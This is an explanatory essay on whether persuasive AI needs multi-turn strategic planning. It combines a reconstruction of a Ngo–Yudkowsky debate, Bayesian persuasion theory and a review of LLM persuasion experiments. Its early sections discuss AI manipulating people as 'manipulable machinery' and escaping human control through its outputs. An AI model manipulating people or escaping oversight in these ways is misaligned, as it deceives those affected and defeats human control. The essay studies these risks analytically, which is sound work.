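# Does effective AI persuasion need multi-turn strategic planning?

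## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. The system is now usually a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write and hold a conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, surveys experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025, on subjects from vaccine appeals to election advertising. It counts as persuasion any intentional attempt to make such a change in a specified direction. A system can try this with one well-written text or over the course of a conversation. Whether it must plan several exchanges ahead to persuade well is an open question, and one argument about the dangers of AI depends on the answer.

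An advocacy group might use an AI system to persuade a legislator to vote for a bill that would make developers test their most powerful models before release. The legislator doubts that advanced AI poses any serious risk.

The system might send her a *single message*, such as a two-page memo that presents the best evidence and ends with replies to the most likely objections. She may not read it, and if she does, the system receives no information about what she thinks while reading.

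Or the system might talk with her. She writes that the bill would drive companies out of her state, and the system replies with information about relocation costs. She writes that the experts disagree, and it responds to that too. If each reply is the best answer to what she has just said, the system is a *reactive persuader*. It uses the whole conversation so far, but doesn't consider where the conversation will be three turns later. A *turn* is one message from the listener and the persuader's reply.

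A *planning persuader* chooses its replies based on what they make possible later in the conversation. It might open by asking the legislator which safety law she is proudest of supporting. The question itself doesn't change her opinion of AI, but if she names a law on aircraft inspection, the system can ask why inspectors shouldn't wait for a crash, and bring up the bill only after she has given the reasons herself. It might also save its best statistic until she has mentioned which sources she trusts.

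Reactive and planning systems differ in how they pick a reply, and a transcript may not show the difference. A reactive persuader can also ask questions, for instance because it learned from text full of good conversationalists who ask them. The writer of a memo can plan ahead too, by imagining the reader's objections and arranging the memo around them, but can't find out which objection the reader actually holds.

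### Where the question comes from

People who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default might naturally hope that some limited, safe AI system could help make the case to publics and governments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's best-known pessimists, touched on that hope in a written debate in September 2021 about how hard it is to make AI safe. They were discussing what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, which his later list of arguments, *AGI Ruin* (2022), defines as a large task that prevents other people from building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that destroys the world. An AGI is roughly a system at least as capable as humans across the board.

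Ngo suggested that an AI might monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Ngo's other suggestion was that an AI might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs about the danger that would scare key decision-makers into holding AI progress back.

Yudkowsky replied to the persuasion proposal that sufficiently compelling arguments "= superhuman manipulation", and that this was "just about the worst domain to try to align". (Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what its makers intend.) Ngo had already said he would rather not go into the geopolitics, and the two moved on, so Yudkowsky's objection there is a single line.

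Yudkowsky gave no reason for the equals sign, and it seems to need one. Ngo's proposal included demonstrations and proofs, and if a legislator changes her mind after watching a demonstration of a real danger, it is far from obvious that anyone has manipulated her. Yudkowsky's reason was probably the test he applied to the monitoring proposal in the same message: if this is possible, why not do it now? *AGI Ruin* states the test more generally. If people can't solve the problem today, they are relying on an AI to do things they could not work out for themselves.

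Applied to persuasion, that test would imply that an AI that convinces governments to stop AI development must be doing something to its listeners that no human advocate can do, because people already make the ordinary arguments and governments have not stopped. This application of the test is a reconstruction, and it overlooks the possibility that an AI might succeed with ordinary arguments by delivering them to every legislator and every voter at once.

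Yudkowsky also thinks that AI persuasion weak enough to be safe would change too little. His example in *AGI Ruin* is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he says would be "cool" but would not stop another developer from destroying the world a few months later. Together, the two texts imply that an AI persuasive enough to turn governments around would already be dangerous. He thinks humanity must get some systems right on the first try, including any that is smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has a two-way channel to them.

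In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a general argument for why strength would make an AI dangerous, mostly through examples such as nanotechnology. The argument rests on what he calls consequentialism, by which he means a search over possible actions for ones whose results score well, not the ethical theory. A cat searches this way when it finds movements that end with the mouse in its claws, wherever the mouse starts. He argued that an AI good enough at such a search in one domain will by default be good at it in neighbouring domains, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

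Ngo asked whether a system that only writes down plans for humans to read would avoid the problem. Yudkowsky granted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but said it would become dangerous once someone gave it the actual situation. A later forum post, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, likewise attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search itself, which is the same for an "oracle" that only outputs plans as for an agent that carries them out. On this view, the legislator's memo is no safer than a conversation if writing a memo that powerful takes the same search.

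Ngo hoped that training could produce systems that spend 99% of their time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the solution. That split is hard to make in persuasion, where the problem itself is to influence people. Neither man makes this point in the debate, but it is perhaps the best reason to think persuasion is an especially bad domain.

### The argument in three steps

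Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky sets out an argument specifically about conversation. The version below is a reconstruction that turns the one-line objection into testable claims.

1. Persuasion strong enough to move publics and governments needs conversation. Single messages won't do it.
2. Conversation that persuasive needs planning. Picking the best reply at each turn won't do it.
3. The planning it needs is the kind that makes an AI agent dangerous.

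Yudkowsky does not commit to the claim about conversation. *AGI Ruin* suggests that a system much smarter than humans could probably escape their control just by producing outputs that they look at, which requires no dialogue.

Yudkowsky does not quite commit himself to the claim about planning either. Ngo asked him about a poet who thinks only a few words ahead and still produces a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky replied, "Planning is one way to succeed at search," and said the danger comes from strong search, whatever the details of the planning. The cat in his example does not obviously imagine its way through a plan, but success and failure have gradually adjusted its brain towards catching mice. By the same logic, a persuader with no lookahead could worry him if enough feedback had tuned its habits towards changing minds. So evidence that good persuaders don't plan would refute the three-step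 argument but not his wider view.

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, wrote in his notes that a plan able to force events into a narrow band is likely to contain many mechanisms for correcting course. He added that replanning as events unfold is easier than foreseeing everything, because the system need only deal with difficulties that are beginning to arise. Applied to the legislator, this favours conversation over memos, since a memo's writer has to anticipate every objection, while a persuader in conversation only has to answer the current one. But answering the current objection is what a reactive persuader does, so Soares's remark is also a reason to doubt that conversation needs planning.

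Each step can fail on its own. If what changes minds is evidence that fits on two pages, conversation may add little, and how well a system plans its turns hardly matters. Or conversation may add a great deal, but only because it lets the system answer the legislator's actual objection. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo starts from the observation that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", including chess, while being far less general than people had expected to be necessary. The same could be true of persuasion. Or the best persuaders may plan, but only over the next few messages, as a chess program plans over moves, without pursuing any goal outside the conversation.

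Planning may also come in degrees. In the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Rohin Shah reports Yudkowsky as arguing that an AI that performs a pivotal act must be producing plans with an enormous impact on the world, and that such plans are consequentialist. Shah expects shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually into this kind of planning, while he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, a persuader might look ahead a little, on some topics and not on others, and anyone making the argument would need to specify how much lookahead is too much.

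The three claims are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives the claim about conversation a 70% chance, and gives each later claim 70% assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all three are true at about 34%. If any of them is false, this particular argument that persuasion leads to danger fails, but strong persuaders could still be dangerous for other reasons, such as how people might use them.

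If strong persuasion needs long-range planning, and such planning needs broad abilities, then no limited AI could win governments over. A sudden jump in persuasive power would then be a warning about what else the system can do. If strong persuasion doesn't need planning, a safety test that looks for long-range planning would miss a very strong persuader.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In the argument, "strong" means able to move publics and governments. Experiments measure something much smaller, usually a change in how much individual people agree with a statement. Noels and colleagues include a study in their survey only if it records some response from the people who received a message, which excludes studies that only analyse the wording.

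In a typical experiment, researchers ask participants to rate how much they agree with a claim, such as "the government should require safety tests for powerful AI models", on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to the persuader or to a control group, which might chat with the same system about an unrelated subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the claim again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 40, that the persuader's group ends at 52, and that the control group drifts up to 43. The drift might come from the day's news, or just from having thought about the question twice. The persuasive effect is what remains after subtracting it:

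(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 percentage points.

Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the persuader with 12 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can also compare the final scores directly (52 − 43 = 9) and use the starting scores to make the estimate more precise.

Some researchers contact the participants again weeks later to see how much of the effect has lasted. If the gap between the groups has shrunk from 9 points to 4, a little under half of the effect remains. Some experiments add a human persuader for comparison, and some record what people do, such as whether they donate. Others only ask readers how persuasive they found a message, which doesn't measure whether it persuaded them.

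An average effect in percentage points leaves out much that matters in the legislator's case. Nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 36 and the rest didn't move, which are very different results for somebody trying to win votes. A legislator whose support goes from 20 to 29 still votes against the bill. She also has a party, donors and colleagues who will argue back next week, while a participant in an experiment often hears only one side. Experimenters can pay people to sit through a conversation, whereas a campaign must first get them to start one, and Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of doing so currently limits what political chatbots can achieve. A made-up statistic that moves people by nine points also scores the same as a real one that does.

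The number doesn't show which method produced the effect, and this is the omission that matters most for the three-step argument. A memo, a reactive persuader and a planning persuader could each produce an effect of nine points, so a large effect from a conversation doesn't show that the system planned anything. To show that, researchers would have to compare two persuaders with the same knowledge and number of turns, only one of which plans ahead.

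## When would planning ahead help a persuader at all?

In a conversation, a persuader picks a reply, sees how the listener responds, and picks again knowing a little more. Decision theorists call this a sequential decision problem. Planning ahead helps only if the reply that persuades the listener most now is sometimes a poor choice for the conversation as a whole.

### Three ways to choose what to say

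Let b₀ be the listener's initial agreement with a claim, on the scale from 0 to 100, and let bₜ be her agreement after turn t of an n-turn conversation. The history hₜ is everything both sides have written before the persuader's reply in turn t. E[…] is an average over whatever the persuader doesn't know, such as which objection the legislator really holds.

The writer of a single message picks the message m that maximises

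E[b₁ − b₀ | m].

A reactive persuader picks, in each turn, the reply a that maximises

E[bₜ − bₜ₋₁ | hₜ, a].

A planning persuader picks a policy π, which is a rule giving a reply for every history that might come up, to maximise

E[bₙ − b₀ | π].

The *value of planning* is the planner's expected total minus the reactive persuader's expected total. It can't be negative if the planner is right about how listeners respond, because the planner could always choose the reactive policy. A planner that is wrong about this can do worse than a reactive persuader by giving up a sure gain now for a later gain that never comes.

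The planner doesn't have to compare every possible policy. It can work backwards from the last turn and give each history a value V, the further change it can still expect from there:

V(hₜ) = max over a of E[(bₜ − bₜ₋₁) + V(hₜ₊₁) | hₜ, a].

The reactive persuader uses the same formula without the V(hₜ₊₁) term. A question that changes nobody's opinion scores zero on the first term, so any value it has comes from V(hₜ₊₁), which the reactive persuader ignores.

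If training has given a system good estimates of V, it can do as well as a planner without looking ahead, by picking the reply with the highest estimate.

### Two listeners and two arguments

Suppose that half of the doubtful legislators fear that companies will leave the state, and the other half think the experts disagree about the risk. The persuader can't tell which kind it is talking to. It has one argument for each worry. The matching argument raises her agreement by 10 points and the wrong one lowers it by 4, perhaps because it answers an objection that had never occurred to her and now has. There are two turns, each with room for one argument or one question, and an argument works only once. Asking a question reveals her type but moves nobody. (All these numbers are invented.)

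A memo with one argument gains ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3 points on average, while a memo with both arguments gains 10 − 4 = 6 points with any reader.

The reactive persuader argues in the first turn because an argument is worth 3 points on average and a question is worth 0. Half the time it guesses right, gains 10 and leaves out the other argument. The other half of the time it loses 4, learns from her answer that it guessed wrong, and gains 10 in the second turn, for a total of 6. Its average score is 8.

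The planner asks first, then uses the matching argument, and scores 10 points every time. Responding to her without planning already raises the score from 6 to 8, so planning adds 2 points, which is exactly the amount lost by guessing wrong half the time.

Now let the wrong argument cost nothing:

| | Wrong argument costs 4 points | Wrong argument costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One argument, one message | 3 | 5 |
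| Both arguments, one message | 6 | 10 |
| Reactive persuader | 8 | 10 |
| Planning persuader | 10 | 10 |

If the wrong argument does no harm, neither planning nor conversation helps, because a memo containing both arguments works as well as anything else. More generally, if the wrong argument subtracts c points, with c below 10, planning adds c/2 points. Planning therefore helps when irrelevant or excess information backfires, as it does by design in one persuasion game that researchers have built. When such information is harmless, a persuader can present many arguments instead of planning which ones to use.

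However, making many arguments works only if the listener takes them in. Suppose the legislator could have any one of ten equally common worries, each answered by a different argument, and wrong arguments do no harm. With two turns and one argument per turn, the reactive persuader finds the right argument a fifth of the time and averages 2 points. A planner who first asks a question that reveals the worry still gets 10. A memo with all ten arguments would also get 10 if she reads it all. An AI system can write ten arguments in seconds, but the legislator still needs time to read them, so her limited attention can make planning worthwhile even when wrong arguments do no harm.

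The planner's question also has to draw out a reliable answer, and people may answer vaguely or name a respectable objection in place of the real one. If her answer points to the right type with probability q, asking and then arguing gains an average of 10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4 points, which beats the reactive persuader's 8 only if q is above 6/7 (about 86%). Below that, the planner should argue straight away, and planning gains nothing. Asking is less risky in a longer conversation. With a third turn, the planner can ask, argue, and correct itself if the answer misled it, for an average of 6 + 4q points, which beats 8 whenever the answer is right more than half the time.

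The limit of one argument per turn also helps the reactive persuader, which may do worse if it can write long replies. Without the limit, it would make both arguments in its first reply, because that gains 6 points immediately instead of 3. It would then finish with 6 points instead of 8, and the value of planning would double to 4 points.

### A single message can be strategic

A persuader can be strategic with a single message, as in the standard economic theory of strategic persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must report the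 outcome honestly.

With no investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the evidence points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees this evidence, she knows the chance of guilt is one half, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants.

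The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, so she isn't being fooled. The prosecutor gains because bad news leaves him no worse off (she was going to acquit anyway), and he makes the good news only strong enough to get a conviction.

A general method for finding the best investigation starts with a graph of the persuader's payoff against the listener's belief. Here the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The next step is to draw the concave closure, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. In this case it rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6, the highest conviction rate any investigation can achieve.

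The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, and Bayes's rule guarantees that it stays the same for every possible investigation. An experimenter who measured persuasion as the change in average agreement would record zero, even though the conviction rate rose from zero to 60%. To cover such cases, the b in the formulas has to stand for whatever the persuader wants, for example 1 if the legislator votes for the bill and 0 if she doesn't. Bayes's rule also implies that a persuader can raise average agreement, as in the example with two arguments, only if it knows that the evidence favours its side or if the listener doesn't fully allow for how the persuader chose what to show her.

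How much a persuader should reveal depends on the kind of decision. A yes-or-no vote resembles the verdict, but Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyze a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician choosing a policy on a continuous scale, such as how strict safety tests should be. In their model, the lobbyist should fund a fully revealing study if his preferred policy depends enough on the facts and no study otherwise, so he never has reason to fund a slanted one.

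All of this relies on the prosecutor's *commitment*, meaning that he fixes the investigation in advance and can't hide or distort what it finds, so the judge can take the evidence at face value. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) points out that a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions and can't commit has no credible way to tell the judge anything useful. He would claim guilt every time, so she would ignore him. For this reason Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the gain under commitment as an upper bound on what any form of communication could achieve with such a listener.

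Dai and colleagues study a persuader that publishes one honest experiment but can then run more in secret and show only the results that suit it. Suppose the published evidence on the bill is just enough to win the legislator's vote, and stronger evidence would make her sponsor the bill. The persuader is then tempted to keep testing and report only successes. The legislator knows this, so she discounts what she sees. If she is unsure enough about how many extra tests the persuader could have run, it ends up strictly below its commitment payoff. If she knew the number, the persuader could show her all the results and lose nothing. An AI system that searched thousands of sources before picking four statistics for a memo probably has this problem badly, because the legislator has no idea what it left out.

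### What if the judge could talk?

The prosecutor plans by working out in advance how the judge will react to each possible result, but he never asks her anything. When Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the theory to a listener with private information, they assume she can't share any of it before the persuader chooses what to show. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows the prior probability of guilt, though the judge still knows it.

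A small variation on the courtroom example shows how much a persuader might gain by asking a question. Suppose half of the judges are lenient and convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.4, and half are strict and require at least 0.6. If the prosecutor can't tell which type he faces, his best investigation is one that satisfies the strict judge, and either judge then convicts half the time (0.3 / 0.6). If he knows which type he faces, he can convince the lenient judge 75% of the time (0.3 / 0.4) and the strict one 50%, for an average of 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than when he doesn't know.

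But the lenient judge may not tell him that she is lenient. If she does, he brings her evidence that only just reaches her threshold, and on average she decides no better than if she had acquitted everyone. She gets better evidence and makes better decisions by posing as strict. A rational judge who sees why he is asking should therefore lie, and the gain from asking disappears. The planner in the example with two arguments got its 2 points from a legislator who answered frankly. Many people do, but a professional negotiator, or a legislator who has dealt with lobbyists for twenty years, may not.

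Researchers also use Bayesian persuasion to study AI persuaders directly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained language models in settings based on it.

### Holding information back over time

The dynamic versions of the theory deal with the other kind of planning, holding a fact back until later. In *Beeps* (Ely 2017), the persuader watches a situation that changes over time and decides when to send messages about it. The main example is an office worker who stops to check her email once she thinks it likely enough that something has arrived. Someone who wants her to keep working controls the beep that announces new email.

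Suppose one email arrives per hour on average, and she checks when the chance of unread mail goes above one half. The formulas in Ely's online appendix then give how long she works under each policy. With no beep, she works for about 42 minutes before checking. With an immediate beep, she knows from silence that the inbox is empty, so she works until the first email arrives, 60 minutes on average. The best policy is to beep 42 minutes after the first email. She can then infer from silence only that nothing arrived more than 42 minutes ago, which keeps her suspicion at exactly one half, and she works for about 102 minutes on average.

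A persuader could find Ely's delayed beep policy while caring only about the present moment. In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014) study an adviser who earns a fee each time a client invests, in a market whose condition keeps changing. Revealing information may win today's investment, but it uses up an advantage the adviser could have exploited tomorrow. They define a "greedy" policy that maximises the chance of investment today while revealing as little as possible. To follow it, the adviser doesn't need to know how the market evolves or how much future fees matter. They prove that this policy is optimal whenever the market has only two possible conditions, and in many cases with more, though they also give a counterexample. Ely's delayed beep is greedy in this sense, because the persuader stays silent while the worker is working anyway and then reveals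 just enough to keep her there.

This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to doubt that strong persuasion needs lookahead. Unlike the plain reactive persuader, however, the greedy adviser reveals only as much as it needs to. A persuader that volunteers everything it knows whenever doing so causes no immediate harm will have nothing left to reveal later. Still, a system could follow the greedy adviser's rule of thumb without planning.

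When the facts are fixed, a persuader may have no reason to spread them out. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, considers a lab head who knows how promising a project is and wants a postdoc to keep working on it. If the postdoc learns nothing about the project as time passes, delaying the news helps only if the lab head is less patient than the postdoc. Delay also helps, however patient the lab head is, if the postdoc would otherwise grow discouraged as weeks pass without a result. In other cases, a single disclosure at the start can be the best policy. The evidence on AI risk available before next week's vote is closer to this case of fixed facts, so on this theory the persuader has little to gain from spreading it out.

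Timing matters more when the listener can put off a decision or walk away. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a firm benefits from spreading its clinical trials over time, and even more from handing them to a third party, which commits it to future testing. Some gradual strategies don't need that commitment. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), a persuader without it can still move the goalposts, as long as it does so in small steps. In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) study an expert who wants to hold a listener's attention for as long as possible. When the two start with different beliefs, the expert often does best by first sending signals that agree with the listener's bias. That expert doesn't care what the listener ends up believing, but a chatbot has to keep the legislator talking before it can change her mind, so it may have reason to open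 with the points on which she is already right.

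## Does a conversation persuade more than a single message?

The most direct way to test whether strong persuasion needs conversation is to randomly assign people to read a message or have a conversation on the same subject, then compare how much each group's views change. Several teams have done this with language models. In the largest trial, the conversations were clearly more persuasive than the message, but the people who read the message also received much less material, so the result doesn't show that the back-and-forth caused the extra persuasion. Most of the smaller trials showed little or no difference, though some of them could easily have missed a modest advantage.

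### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a few statements expressing one political opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers drew the opinions from a politically balanced list of 707 and told the model to argue for the assigned opinion using one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

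Participants earned a fixed fee and could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so most people seem to have stayed because they wanted to. The team also counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims made by the models in a little over 91,000 conversations, or about five per conversation.

Most of the project compares different kinds of conversation, but two experiments also had a group that read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the message in the first experiment and GPT-4.5 in the third. In the version that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points and that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people 3.60 points more.

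The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the reported effects, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% may be an error or may come from a slightly different estimate. Either way, conversation increased the persuasive effect by roughly half compared with a single message, and with samples this large, neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

The messages achieved about two thirds of the effect of the full conversations, which moved people by about 9.0 and 10.5 points. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the average conversation took nine minutes. An advocacy group with only one minute of a legislator's time would probably do better with a memo than with a conversation.

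Conversation's gain of one half over single messages is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than we would expect if conversation could persuade publics and governments and single messages couldn't, which is the claim under test.

### Trials that showed little or no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to help and found no clear sign that it did. They ran two experiments on Americans in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 participants and one with 1,819 about the place of politics in school classrooms. Except with people who began neutral, GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position. It used one of four methods:

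- a generic message, the same in substance for everybody
- a message tailored to the participant's demographic and political background
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly for the other side
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to voice their own reasons for changing.

Two control groups read or chatted about board games instead. Each method had around 300 participants in each experiment.

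Argyle and colleagues predicted that each method in the list would have a larger effect than the one before. The two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects on both subjects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. They plot each method's effect but give figures only for the overall range, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. GPT-4 had effects of a similar size on participants' stated willingness to vote for a candidate who held the view it had argued for.

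The motivational interview had a weak result even though it is the method that looks most like planning. It starts with questions and lets the listener reach the conclusion herself, like the system that asks the legislator which safety law she is proudest of. But the instructions in this condition also barred GPT-4 from introducing new arguments, whereas a planner asks questions in order to choose a better argument afterwards. The result is evidence against using questions as a substitute for arguments, but it is little evidence on whether asking questions first makes a later argument more persuasive.

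How much these experiments conflict with the larger trial depends on whether conversation adds a fixed number of points or multiplies a message's effect. Argyle and colleagues designed them to detect differences of 2 points or more, and later calculated that they could detect differences above about 1.5. They would probably have detected a gain of 3 points. However, conversation in the larger trial added about half of the message's effect, and half of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1.25 to 2. If conversation multiplies the effect, Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed the gain. Their results don't suggest a missed gain, though, because they note that the single messages did as well as the conversations and in some cases better.

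The choice of subject may also matter. The researchers chose both subjects because they were divisive, and Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times. A list of 707 British political opinions must include many on which most people have heard few arguments, so a system that keeps talking has more to tell them about those issues.

### Chatbots and health leaflets

The question matters to health services because a message takes everyone less time than a conversation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Each participant either read one text (an unrelated short story, a patient leaflet by medical experts or a message by GPT-4.1) or talked with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use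 motivational interviewing. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes reading or talking. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take a stool test or have a colonoscopy within a year.

Compared with the short story, the leaflet raised intentions to take a stool test by 7.5 points, the AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. The chatbot therefore beat the leaflet by about 6 points, but the AI message achieved nearly all of that advantage without a conversation. A trial that compares a chatbot only with an ordinary leaflet can't show whether the chatbot did better because of the conversation or because the AI wrote better material.

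On colonoscopies, the chatbot did about a point worse than the AI message, and neither beat the leaflet. Neither difference between the two AI formats was significant.

Sehgal and colleagues say they have not shown the two formats to be equivalent. For the stool test, the 90% confidence interval for the chatbot's advantage over the message runs from −3.05 to 4.82 points, which includes gains of 3 or 3.6 points, as in the largest trial. They had also planned for 1,096 participants but ran out of eligible people.

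Three other details make the trial hard to interpret. Although the researchers say they standardised the formats for length, the chatbot averaged 1,226 words and people spent about three minutes longer with it than with the message, so the chatbot group may have received more material. On the other hand, the chatbot group knew they were talking to an AI, while the researchers didn't tell the message group who had written the text. The chatbot also did not stick closely to motivational interviewing, since it taught people facts in about 65% of its turns and almost never prompted them to consider another perspective.

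Vaccine chatbots have not clearly outperformed leaflets either. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial in which a three-minute conversation about the vaccine for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, did not outperform a public health factsheet that took the same time. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to no message, public health materials, a standard chatbot or a chatbot that kept its replies short. The standard chatbot averaged 821 words. The brief one averaged 373 but had more exchanges with each parent. Comparing the two could help separate the effect of taking turns from the effect of receiving more text.

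That trial also points to a drawback of conversation. Of the parents assigned to the leaflet, 87% gave an immediate answer about their vaccination intentions, compared with 81% of those assigned to a chatbot. If the missing parents gave up partway through, a chatbot has to persuade those who stay somewhat better to match the leaflet. In the colorectal trial, however, slightly more people dropped out after the message than after the chatbot.

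### A small trial in Hebrew

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared single messages with conversations for both human and AI persuaders. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Participants then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five with a person or GPT-4 on the messaging app Telegram, and answered the questions again.

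People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the AI and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With a human instead of the AI, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. Each group of 50 people gave 250 answers, so the AI's conversations changed only two more answers than its paragraphs did (48 versus 46).

Havin and Kleinman interpret this as evidence that the format makes no difference, but the experiment is a weak test of persuasion. They counted any change of answer, including changes away from what the participant's partner had argued. They assigned the AI's opinions at random, so it often agreed with the participant from the start, and nobody in the human conversations was told to persuade. No group simply answered the questions twice, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway. They found that people were especially likely to change an answer if their partner had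 disagreed with them at the start, and that this pattern was stronger in live conversation. That may be a sign of persuasion that doesn't show up in the overall percentages.

### More conversation or just more content?

A conversation gives the persuader room to say more, but so does a longer text. An experiment that compares a short message with a long conversation therefore changes both how much the persuader can say and whether the persuader can respond. In the invented example with two kinds of legislator, the reactive persuader beat the one-argument memo by 5 points, of which 3 came from including the second argument and 2 from being able to respond.

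The largest trial has this problem, because one group read 200 words while the other had a conversation averaging nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal and also holds for written messages, ten to twelve extra claims would explain the conversation's whole advantage. The average conversation contained only about five claims, but that average includes conversations with much weaker models, and some of the strongest models' conversations contained far more. Extra content could therefore explain all or only part of the advantage.

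Argyle and colleagues tried to check that their methods differed in format but not in content. They had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, and the summaries were very similar across methods. This suggests the persuader made the same general argument in each case. The similar summaries can't show that the amount of content was equal, because a conversation with six arguments and a message with two might have the same one-sentence summary.

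*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to holding the content fixed. Walter wanted to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. One group read a list of ten arguments he had prepared, five for each side. A second group talked with GPT-4o, which had the same list. A third group talked with another participant, who could also see the list and would earn a dollar for changing the other person's mind.

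In summary, Walter reports that all three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. But in his detailed results, the average distance from the middle of the scale fell by 0.24 of a scale point after the text, 0.14 after the AI conversation and 0.10 after the human one, and the last drop could be due to chance. In an analysis that adjusts for people's starting positions and backgrounds, the text's effect was larger than the AI's by about 0.13, a barely significant difference. That analysis also adjusts for how much people said they had learned, which the text or conversation itself affected, so it is weak evidence that text is better. Still, none of the results suggest that conversation is better.

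This experiment had no untreated group, so some of each change may have happened without any persuasion. This affects the estimated sizes of the three effects more than the comparison between them.

Walter gave each persuader the same material, but only the readers got all ten arguments. The AI conversations covered a median of five, including four from the list, and the human conversations covered three. The text therefore had more content than the conversations, the reverse of the problem in the largest trial, and conversation lost its advantage. The text also included arguments for the reader's own side, which might help to moderate people's views but would be odd in a memo to a doubtful legislator.

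Participants told Walter that the AI had addressed their individual concerns much better than the text or the human had, and they enjoyed the AI conversation the most. A reactive persuader is supposed to be good at addressing such concerns, yet the people who talked to the AI moved no further than those who read the text. Within the AI conversations, each extra argument was associated with about 0.1 of a scale point *less* movement towards the middle. Walter suggests that the later arguments added little new information and put people off. Alternatively, the AI may have given more arguments to people who resisted.

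Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, did control which facts each participant received. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with one supporting fact, such as the claim that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make new aluminium. Each participant got the five facts on one subject through an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Software tracked which facts had come up and kept the chat and the game going until the participant had seen all five.

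Here conversation did better than the essay on some measures. Of the people who chatted, 79% said the subject had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. The gap was smaller for belief that the behaviour works (69% against 57%), and there was no gap for intentions to act (29% in both groups). Interactivity alone was evidently not enough, since the game was also interactive and contained the same facts, but only 14% of its players said the subject had become more important to them.

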